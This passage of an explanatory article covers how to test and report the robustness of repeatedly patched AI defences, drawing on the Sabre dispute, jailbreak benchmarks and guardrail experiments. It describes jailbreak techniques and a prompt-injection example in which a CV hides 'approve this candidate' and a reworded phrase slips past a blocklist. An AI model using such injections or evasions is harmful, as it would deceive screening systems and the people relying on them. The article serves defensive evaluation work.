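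| Version of Sabre | What the authors changed | What Carlini changed | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public code | – | removed an approximation of the gradient | 0% |
| Second, released by late March 2024 | added a component that includes rounding | added an approximation for the rounding step | below baseline levels |
| Third, sent in late May 2024 | about 300 lines of code | disabled one line during the attack | 0% |

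Diallo and Patras said they had left the new component out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini argues that if Sabre needs the component to be secure, the paper should have described it, and if Sabre doesn't need it, the version without it should have withstood attack. He accepts that research code may contain bugs, especially after authors tidy it for release, but he objects that the fixes added new parts to the defence.

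The authors also said that Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one because it removes noise from its inputs. Carlini replies that this would still make the paper's attack weaker than no attack.

Diallo and Patras don't appear to have published a separate reply, so their side of the correspondence is known mainly from Carlini's account. Readers can check the breaks more easily, because Carlini printed the exact lines he changed for the first two.

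### Which version the claim belongs to

If the experiments in the Sabre paper used the first public code, a bug produced the published figures and Carlini's first attack refutes them. If the experiments included the extra component, the figures are for a defence that the paper doesn't describe, and nobody could rebuild it from the paper. In either case, the third version can't support the published figures, because even if it had withstood attack, it would have supported only a new claim about the new code.

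Authors can avoid this confusion by stating which version of the code produced each result, using the unique identifier that code repositories already give every saved version. Carlini's own paper has a first version dated 6 May and revisions dated 27 May and 1 July, all public, so readers can see what he had claimed by each date.

### When a patch makes a new defence

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had to decide which defences were really different when they built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that attack published defences. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of adversarial training, but the benchmark includes only one or a few because an attack on one variant would very probably work on the others. It includes several versions of the same defence when they differ significantly, for example by using very different techniques.

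Their choice suggests a practical rule for patches. A patched version needs its own evaluation, even if its name hasn't changed, when the best attack on it differs from the best attack on the old version. Otherwise, the two are the same defence for testing purposes. By this rule Sabre was three defences, since each version required a different change to the attack.

The rule also protects authors from unfair refutations. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a successful attack on an implementation in their benchmark does not definitively break the defence, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Attackers should therefore test the version the authors endorse. But the authors have to specify that version and make it available, or they can answer every break by pointing to a version that nobody has been able to test.

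### Who should test the patch

Whoever patches a defence should be the first to test it again, because they are making the claim and know what they changed. They can't count on anyone else to do it. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics rarely regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, and published attack papers tend to break many at once. Someone who breaks the third version of one defence has even less to publish.

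Outsiders may not even be able to run the code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues identified 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different defences, but could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

AI agents could make repeated testing cheaper. In the benchmark's March 2025 results, the best agent on real research code cut accuracy to less than half its normal level for 11 of 51 implementations. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At these prices, authors could run an agent against every patch, but a failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness if the agent fails against most defences. Another agent broke 18 of the benchmark's 24 simplified defences, which were written as exercises, so an agent's success on exercises is a poor guide to how it will perform on research code.

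### What the conference should do with the record

Carlini asked the conference's programme chairs to help him get the missing details of Sabre. After several exchanges produced nothing new, he wrote about the dispute on his website.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap at the largest machine-learning conferences. A journal can attach a correction to a paper or retract it, but these conferences generally have no editors with the power to do either, and they can't compel authors to withdraw a paper. Critics publish on blogs and social media instead, where nobody independent checks their claims. Unchecked criticism can harm researchers whose work was sound. It also lets researchers whose work was flawed dismiss valid criticism, because only their paper has passed peer review.

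Even a peer-reviewed critique may reach few readers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a reply in the journal *Distill* to a well-known paper on adversarial examples. The reply has 2% as many citations as the original paper.

They propose that the conferences create a track for critiques and let the criticised authors take part in the peer review. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own papers, which would help those who break their own defence after publication and currently have nowhere prominent to say so. But reviewers might still reject a paper that breaks one defence with one changed line, and an annual conference is too slow for a dispute in which the code changes every few weeks.

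A dated note attached to the paper would be quicker. The IEEE symposium already prints some of its reviewers' views with accepted papers. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), a paper on hidden weaknesses that appear when software prepares a model to run, includes the committee's reasons for acceptance and headings for "noteworthy concerns" and the authors' response. The committee writes its part before publication, so it can't cover later attacks, but the conference could use the same format for them. For Sabre, a note could list each version, the attack that broke it and the authors' answer. That would be more useful than removing the paper, since other researchers may have similar ideas and need to know how Sabre failed.

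### Picking the version that survived

Developers who try many versions of a defence will probably find one that survives by luck. Suppose they build ten equally strong versions, and each attack campaign has a 50% chance of breaking any given version. A version then survives three campaigns with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that none of the ten survives all three is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one does is about 74%.

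In general, for m versions, k campaigns against each and a break rate of p,

chance of at least one survivor = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^k]^m.

The table gives this chance for a break rate of 50%.

| Versions tried | Survivor after three campaigns | Survivor after five campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 9% |
| 5 | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 74% | 27% |
| 20 | 93% | 47% |

A paper that describes only the version of the defence that survived would report three attack campaigns, none of which broke it. The next campaign would still have an even chance of breaking that version.

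The calculation assumes that the versions succeed or fail independently. Versions from one team usually share code and weaknesses, which makes it less likely that one survives by luck. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 12.5%, as for a single version. Real cases probably lie between 12.5% and 74%, and readers can't narrow that range unless the authors say how many versions they tried and how those versions differed.

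Developers who patch one version after another have the same problem as those who wait for a clean streak. Even if their patches make no difference, they will eventually get a version that survives three campaigns, and it will take them eight versions on average.

The remedy is to choose a version, stop changing it and run new campaigns against it. Five are enough here, because a version with a 50% break rate would survive them all only 3% of the time. If the developers instead ran more campaigns during the selection, they would need eight against each of the ten versions, or up to 80 in total, to keep the chance of a lucky survivor below 5%. Running three against each version and five more against the chosen one takes at most 35.

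### Old attacks and new attacks

Developers should test a patch against the attack that prompted it, because the patch may not work. Passing that test is only weak evidence that the patch stops other attacks, since the developers knew the attack when they wrote it. The second version of Sabre was meant to stop Carlini's first attack, which followed the true gradient. Its rounding hid the gradient but didn't remove the adversarial examples, and an attack that accounted for the rounding found them.

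The same thing can happen with text. Suppose an applicant gets past a recruiter's filter by hiding "approve this candidate" in a CV, and the developers add a rule that blocks the phrase. Replaying the old CV will show that the rule works, but an applicant who knows about the rule will write "this candidate has already passed screening", which the rule misses. Only a new adaptive attack tests whether the developers fixed the weakness or just blocked one way of exploiting it.

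Testers also need to check that the patched system still does its job, because a test that counts only blocked attacks would score a broken service as a success. In an experiment in *RvB*, the 2026 study of attack-and-patch cycles mentioned earlier, AI agents repaired ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program. When the agents cooperated without an adversary, as many as 60% of cases ended with the attack blocked and the service broken. When the repairing agent worked from an attacking agent's reports, no cases ended this way.

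### Testing every version against every round

Cross-round testing runs the attacks from each round against every version of the defence. *RvB* uses a form of it in an experiment with a guardrail for a small language model. The researchers chose a model with weak safety training to make the guardrail's effect easier to see.

In each round, an attacking system gets up to 30 attempts at each harmful request. A second model studies the prompts that got past the guardrail and writes new rules to block them. *RvB* measures how well the guardrail from round i, called G_i, handles A_j, the set of successful attack prompts from round j:

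CRDE(i, j) = (number of prompts in A_j that G_i blocks) / (number of prompts in A_j), for j ≤ i.

Cross-round defence efficacy (CRDE) is meant to detect catastrophic forgetting, which here would mean that new rules weaken protection against old attacks. *RvB* instead found that later guardrails also did better against attacks from earlier rounds.

But the condition j ≤ i means that the guardrail's rules were written after all of those attacks had succeeded. A high score therefore shows that the guardrail works against old attacks, but not how well it would work against new ones.

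*RvB* measures that separately, as the share of harmful requests for which all of a round's fresh attacks fail. Over four rounds this share rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. The guardrail became harder to beat, but the attacker still succeeded on 55% of requests in the last round. The attacking agents started each round without their memory of earlier rounds. Attackers that remember may do better, as they did in the contests run by Jain and colleagues.

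The study defines each round's fresh attacks as a test of the previous round's guardrail, so the 45% is a result for the third guardrail. The study tested the fourth and final guardrail on old attacks and on prompts from four other benchmarks, but not on fresh adaptive attacks. The benchmark prompts are a poor substitute for those. The initial guardrail stopped none of the adaptive attacks, yet its defence success rate on JailbreakBench, one of the four benchmarks, was 96%, compared with 99% for the final guardrail.

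A fuller test would run every round of attacks against every version, including later attacks on earlier versions. It should use all the attacks from each round, because if only the successful ones are kept, the version they beat will automatically fail every time. The invented results below are for two filters that might protect the recruiter's tool. Attackers designed round 1 for version 1, the developers then wrote version 2, the attackers studied it before round 2, and so on. Each cell shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded.

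| Filter and version | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, version 1 | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Filter A, version 2 | 30 | 60 | 64 |
| Filter A, version 3 | 12 | 22 | 35 |
| Filter B, version 1 | 80 | 40 | 35 |
| Filter B, version 2 | 2 | 80 | 45 |
| Filter B, version 3 | 55 | 3 | 80 |

If the developers only replayed the attacks that prompted each patch, Filter B would look much better. Its patches cut the successes of those attacks from 80 to 2 and then from 80 to 3, while Filter A's cut them from 80 to 30 and then from 60 to 22. Fresh attacks designed against each version give the opposite ranking. They succeeded 80, 60 and 35 times against successive versions of Filter A, and 80 times against every version of Filter B. Filter A's patches also made it more resistant to new attacks, while Filter B's only blocked the attacks that prompted them.

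The rest of the grid shows that Filter B's second patch undid much of the first, since round 1 attacks succeeded twice against version 2 but 55 times against version 3. Round 3 attacks worked far better on version 3 than on version 1, which suggests that the patches introduced a new weakness.

The comparison is fair only if the attackers put in similar effort each round. If they had spent a week on round 1 and an afternoon on round 3, Filter A's falling numbers might reflect the shorter search. The last version also needs its own round of attacks, as version 3 has here, but this need not be expensive. *RvB* estimates that its four guardrail rounds cost $1.00, $2.10, $3.70 and $4.31, so a fresh attack on the final guardrail would probably have cost a few dollars more.

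## How should repeated attack results be reported?

A single attack success rate is rarely enough for readers to interpret repeated attacks on the final version of a defence, because the rate depends on how many attempts the attacker had, how the testers combined the results and how often the judge was wrong.

### Success within a number of attempts

If each attempt on a target has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

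1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, which gives it about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts and a 98% chance within 400.

The formula works for one target, but it can be badly wrong if p is an average over many targets. Suppose half the targets have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts will break about 84% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 42% of all targets.

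| Attempts per target | Every target has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per target can't distinguish these two defences. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of the open model Llama 2 and varied settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. At most settings, about 20% of single responses counted as successes, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but on others they turned almost no chance of success into a small one, and those small chances added up over 49 responses.

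Testers should therefore publish a curve that shows the share of targets broken within each number of attempts. They don't need a separate experiment for every point. If they collect n independent responses for a target and c of them are successes, they can estimate the chance of success within any smaller number of attempts k:

estimated success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Researchers who test code-writing models use the same estimator for a measure called pass@k.

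Suppose 2 of 100 responses are successes. A random choice of 50 responses misses both with probability 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%, so the estimated success within 50 attempts is 75%. Putting the measured rate of p = 2% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^50 gives 64%. That method underestimates success on average, because errors in p don't cancel out when 1 − p is raised to a high power. Testers should make the estimate for each target separately and then average the results.

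The estimator requires testers to fix n in advance and keep sampling after the first success. It can't predict success beyond n attempts. It also doesn't work for an attacker who learns, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones and testers can't shuffle them. For such an attacker, testers should plot the share of campaigns that had succeeded by each attempt, in the order the attempts happened. The results from Jain and colleagues' contests have this form, giving the success rate after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 rounds.

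### The best attack on each target

When testers use several attacks, the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends scoring each target by the best attack on it, so a target counts as broken if any attack breaks it, as in AutoAttack. Many papers instead calculate a success rate for each attack and report the highest.

The choice can change which defence looks better. In this invented example, testers try two attacks on the same 100 targets.

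| | Broken by attack X | Broken by attack Y | Broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Defence B | 35 | 40 | 42 |

The strongest single attack breaks 30 targets on Defence A and 40 on Defence B, so Defence A is better by that measure. But an attacker who can use both attacks will break more targets on Defence A than on Defence B, because the two attacks break entirely different targets on Defence A and mostly the same ones on Defence B.

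Carlini and colleagues say the two methods often give very similar results in practice. They still prefer the per-target figure, partly because it avoids claims that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which are not useful if one of the attacks is weak.

With language models, the budget for the combined figure should include the attempts from every attack. If each of two attacks gets 50 attempts per target, the last column shows success within 100 attempts, and readers should not compare it with another paper's result for 50 attempts.

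### How judge errors accumulate

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, a defence that never fails would appear to fail on 63% of targets after 100 attempts on each. Real errors are often related, since a judge may repeatedly mislabel the same kind of response, so the true figure could be much lower or vary greatly between targets.

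Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. The simplest judge counted a response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

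One attack translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the responses back. Its success rate was the highest of the eight attacks under the phrase-matching judge (96.0%) but the lowest under Qwen3 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrases, but they didn't help the attacker.

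No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, while Qwen3 gave it a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3 against independent human labels, so its scores may be wrong.

They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, no requests counted as successes under any judge. With 100 responses per request, 100% of requests counted as successes under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The lower figures are still consistent with the finding by Angell and colleagues that repeating a plain request sometimes succeeds.

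If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let α be the true success rate for single responses, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

and solving for α gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge's error rates must be measured on the same defence and attack, because they can differ even when its overall accuracy is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The success rate measured with the judge is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

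When a defence is strong, few attacks succeed, so it is hard to measure how often the judge misses a success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares its judge's verdicts with human labels for several models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 successful attacks (about 25%). For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the labelled sample contained no successful attacks, so there was no way to calculate a miss rate. Testers can estimate the miss rate from attacks on the undefended system, but the judge may be more or less accurate on the defended system's responses.

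False positives are easier to deal with, because people can check every success the judge reports when there are only a few. Checking matters most when the attack uses the judge's scores to choose its next attempt, because this may produce attempts that fool the judge without breaking the defence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final result.

### When two success rates are comparable

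Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to describe quantities that are meaningful to compare. They use the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment could look better just because its patients had less time to die.

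They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, while GCG had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, whereas GCG got a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time given 392 responses.

The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when Nguyen and colleagues gave both the same limit on responses per request. With up to 25 responses, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, limited to one response, succeeded on 32%. When both could use up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole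 reversal. The researchers ran each version once.

An attack that uses many attempts also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study with the same requests and about 50 attempts reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks may have worked no better than repeating the unaltered request.

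The second condition is measurement validity, meaning the test must measure what the researchers say it measures. Inaccurate judges and badly chosen targets both violate it. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. How often a model answers such requests doesn't necessarily show how unsafe it is or how well a defence works.

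They recommend that researchers define what they want to measure, make sure the quantities they compare match, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. Researchers usually can't fix these problems afterwards unless they kept detailed records of individual attempts.

### Effort to the first break

If attackers can eventually break nearly every defence, the effort they need may be more informative than their success rate. An early paper to measure this effort is *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers trained a classifier to detect story passages in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to write injuries that it would miss. After training it on the contractors' successful attacks, they measured how long new ones took to find.

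| | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working by hand | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Contractors with a tool that suggested changes of wording | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Ordinary testing would not have revealed this difference, because every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random set of passages.

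Redwood Research's project had aimed for a system that, as far as the researchers could tell, never produced text describing an injury. One reader objected that doubling the attacker's effort did not substantially increase robustness. The team later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its first announcement had been too positive and that the classifier was not robust. One researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to get it to accept a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies.

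Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, in which case attackers with a different style might not have needed twice as long. A fair comparison of times requires the same standard of success for the first and final classifiers, but the contractors' passages tended to be borderline cases, and those that beat the final classifier seemed somewhat milder than those that beat the first.

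AISI now also reports how long experts take to attack commercial models. For two systems released six months apart, it measured the time needed to find a universal jailbreak that would unlock answers about the misuse of biology. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This is good evidence of progress on that kind of request, but a single break time for each system is an imprecise measurement. If two systems were equally strong and the chance of a break was constant from minute to minute, the second would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one of every 41 comparisons. Luck is a less likely explanation here because a new jailbreak was needed. But the 10 minutes don't include the time others spent discovering the public weakness.

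AISI found that the difficulty of breaking a model varies widely by developer, kind of request and form of access, and that downloadable models are much easier to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of its red team, gives jailbreak times of about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and about five hours for others. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These times are for skilled specialists, and AISI expects novices to take far longer.

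*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures attack effort in money. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. These figures describe a fairly unskilled attacker, because an expert who learns from the results could probably find more jailbreaks.

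The average cost per jailbreak can be much lower than the cost of the first one. Suppose testers spend $2,000 to find a jailbreak, then $100 in total to find 99 small variations that also work. The average is $21, but an attacker starting from nothing would need about $2,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates the cost of the first jailbreak as well as the average. The times from Redwood Research are averages (total time divided by the number of successes).

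### Campaigns that end without a break

Some campaigns end before the attack succeeds. Statisticians call such results censored, because the testers know only that a break would have taken longer than they spent. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose testers run five campaigns with a limit of ten hours each:

| Campaign | Length | How it ended |
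|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | break |
| 2 | 4 hours | abandoned because of a power cut |
| 3 | 5 hours | break |
| 4 | 9 hours | break |
| 5 | 10 hours | reached the limit unbroken |

In an example with five attack campaigns totalling 30 hours, three break the defence and two stop without a break. Averaging only the three successful campaigns gives 5.3 hours to a break, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. Counting all five endings as breaks gives six hours, which is still too low. If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, the right estimate of the average time to a break is the total time divided by the number of breaks, or 30/3 = 10 hours.

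The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't need that assumption. It tracks the share of campaigns that haven't yet succeeded and updates it after each success. At two hours, one of the five campaigns succeeds, leaving 80%. The power cut then removes one campaign from the count, but the share stays at 80% because that campaign hadn't succeeded. At five hours, one of the remaining three succeeds, leaving 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At nine hours, one of the remaining two succeeds, leaving 27%. The testers would therefore estimate that 73% of campaigns succeed within ten hours. Dividing three successes by five campaigns would give 60%, but that treats the abandoned campaign as if it had run for the full ten hours without succeeding.

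Both methods assume that when a campaign ends early, the reason is unrelated to its chance of success, as with a power cut. The defence will seem weaker than it is if testers give up on campaigns that look hopeless, and stronger if developers halt campaigns that are going well. Testers should therefore say why each campaign ended.

If no campaign succeeds, the testers can give only a lower limit on the average time to a break. If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, the rule of three puts that limit at a third of the total testing time, with 95% confidence. Thirty hours without a break would support a claim of at least ten hours. FAR.AI gives a lower limit on cost for the two strongest models it tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no universal jailbreak for either and estimates that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

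### A model report

Kaur provides a template for reporting tests in which no attack succeeded. The template includes the threat model, the attack procedure, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and successes, the upper bound, the smallest failure rate the test was designed to detect, and the results of a positive control. Testers already have most of this information, so reporting it takes no extra work. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers, only one harm rate came with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

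The report below follows much of that template, with additions for patched defences and imperfect judges. The defence, a filter for the recruiter's tool, and all the results are invented.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 3 of the filter, with the identifier of the saved code. The tool and its underlying model stayed the same throughout. |
| Threat model | An applicant wants an interview despite lacking the required qualifications. The applicant knows how the filter works and can practise on a private copy of the whole system. |
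| Success | The tool's written assessment recommends the applicant, and a person confirms it. |
| Attack | A search program adapted to version 3, which rewrites the hidden text after each failure. |
| Unit | One campaign, started afresh, for one vacancy. |
| Budget | Up to 200 CVs per campaign. The testers chose this limit for reasons of cost, and nothing imposes it on real applicants. |
| Stopping rule | Thirty campaigns, each ending at the first confirmed success or after 200 CVs. The testers set this rule after finishing version 3 and before attacking it. |
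| All campaigns on version 3 | 28 completed without a success. Two abandoned, after 60 and 140 CVs, when the service running the attack program failed. |
| Earlier versions | Version 1: 11 of 12 campaigns succeeded. Version 2: 4 of 10. |
| Undefended control | Without the filter, 10 of 10 campaigns succeeded. |
| Positive control | Against a filter with a planted gap, 3 of 10 campaigns had succeeded after 50 CVs, 5 after 100 and 8 after 200. |
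| Judge accuracy | The automated judge wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless assessments and missed 4 of 100 known successes. People checked all 51 assessments that it flagged for version 3 and confirmed none as a success. |
| Upper bound (95%) | 10.1% of campaigns, based on the 28 that finished. 19.5% if both abandoned campaigns would have succeeded. |
| Effect on ordinary use | The filter blocked 3 of 400 genuine CVs. |

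The testers chose thirty campaigns because, if the attack's true success rate were 10%, they would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. Abandoning two campaigns left them with slightly less evidence than planned. Since the service failure had nothing to do with the filter, 10.1% is a reasonable bound, but the higher figure shows a sceptical reader how much the missing results could matter.

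The judge's misses raise the bound a little. If each successful campaign contained only one successful CV, the judge would miss about 4% of those campaigns, and the bound would be about 10.6%. The false positives don't affect the result because people checked every flagged assessment. Without those checks, the reported breaks might have included many harmless assessments.

The positive control shows that the attack can find a gap, but 200 CVs may be too few. The attack's success rate was still rising between 100 and 200 CVs, so a filter with a similar gap might pass this test and fail a longer one.

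Kaur's template also includes an entry for how often the attack would beat an acceptable defence. The testers have no system they know to be acceptable, so they should write "not estimated" and leave out any calculation that depends on the figure. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that reports must allow entries such as "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence", because otherwise people may fill in the form without evidence.

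Palia and colleagues also warn against treating the results of a search for failures as an estimate of how often they will happen in use. The 4 successes in 10 campaigns against version 2 show that it was vulnerable, but not that 40% of dishonest applicants would have got past it. Most applicants would not run a search program, and some might know a better attack.

The testers should release a log of every attempt with the report, in order, including failed calls and retries. Other researchers could then apply a different judge or work out what the testers would have found with a smaller budget. If some attacks are too dangerous to publish, the testers can still release the outcomes and share the texts with researchers they trust.

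Palia and colleagues would have every report end with a statement of what the evidence supports and what it does not establish. For version 3 of the filter, that statement could be:

"In 28 completed campaigns of 200 attempts each, our search program never got an unqualified applicant past version 3. We are 95% confident that it would succeed in at most about 11% of similar campaigns. We did not test other attack programs, human attackers or longer campaigns."
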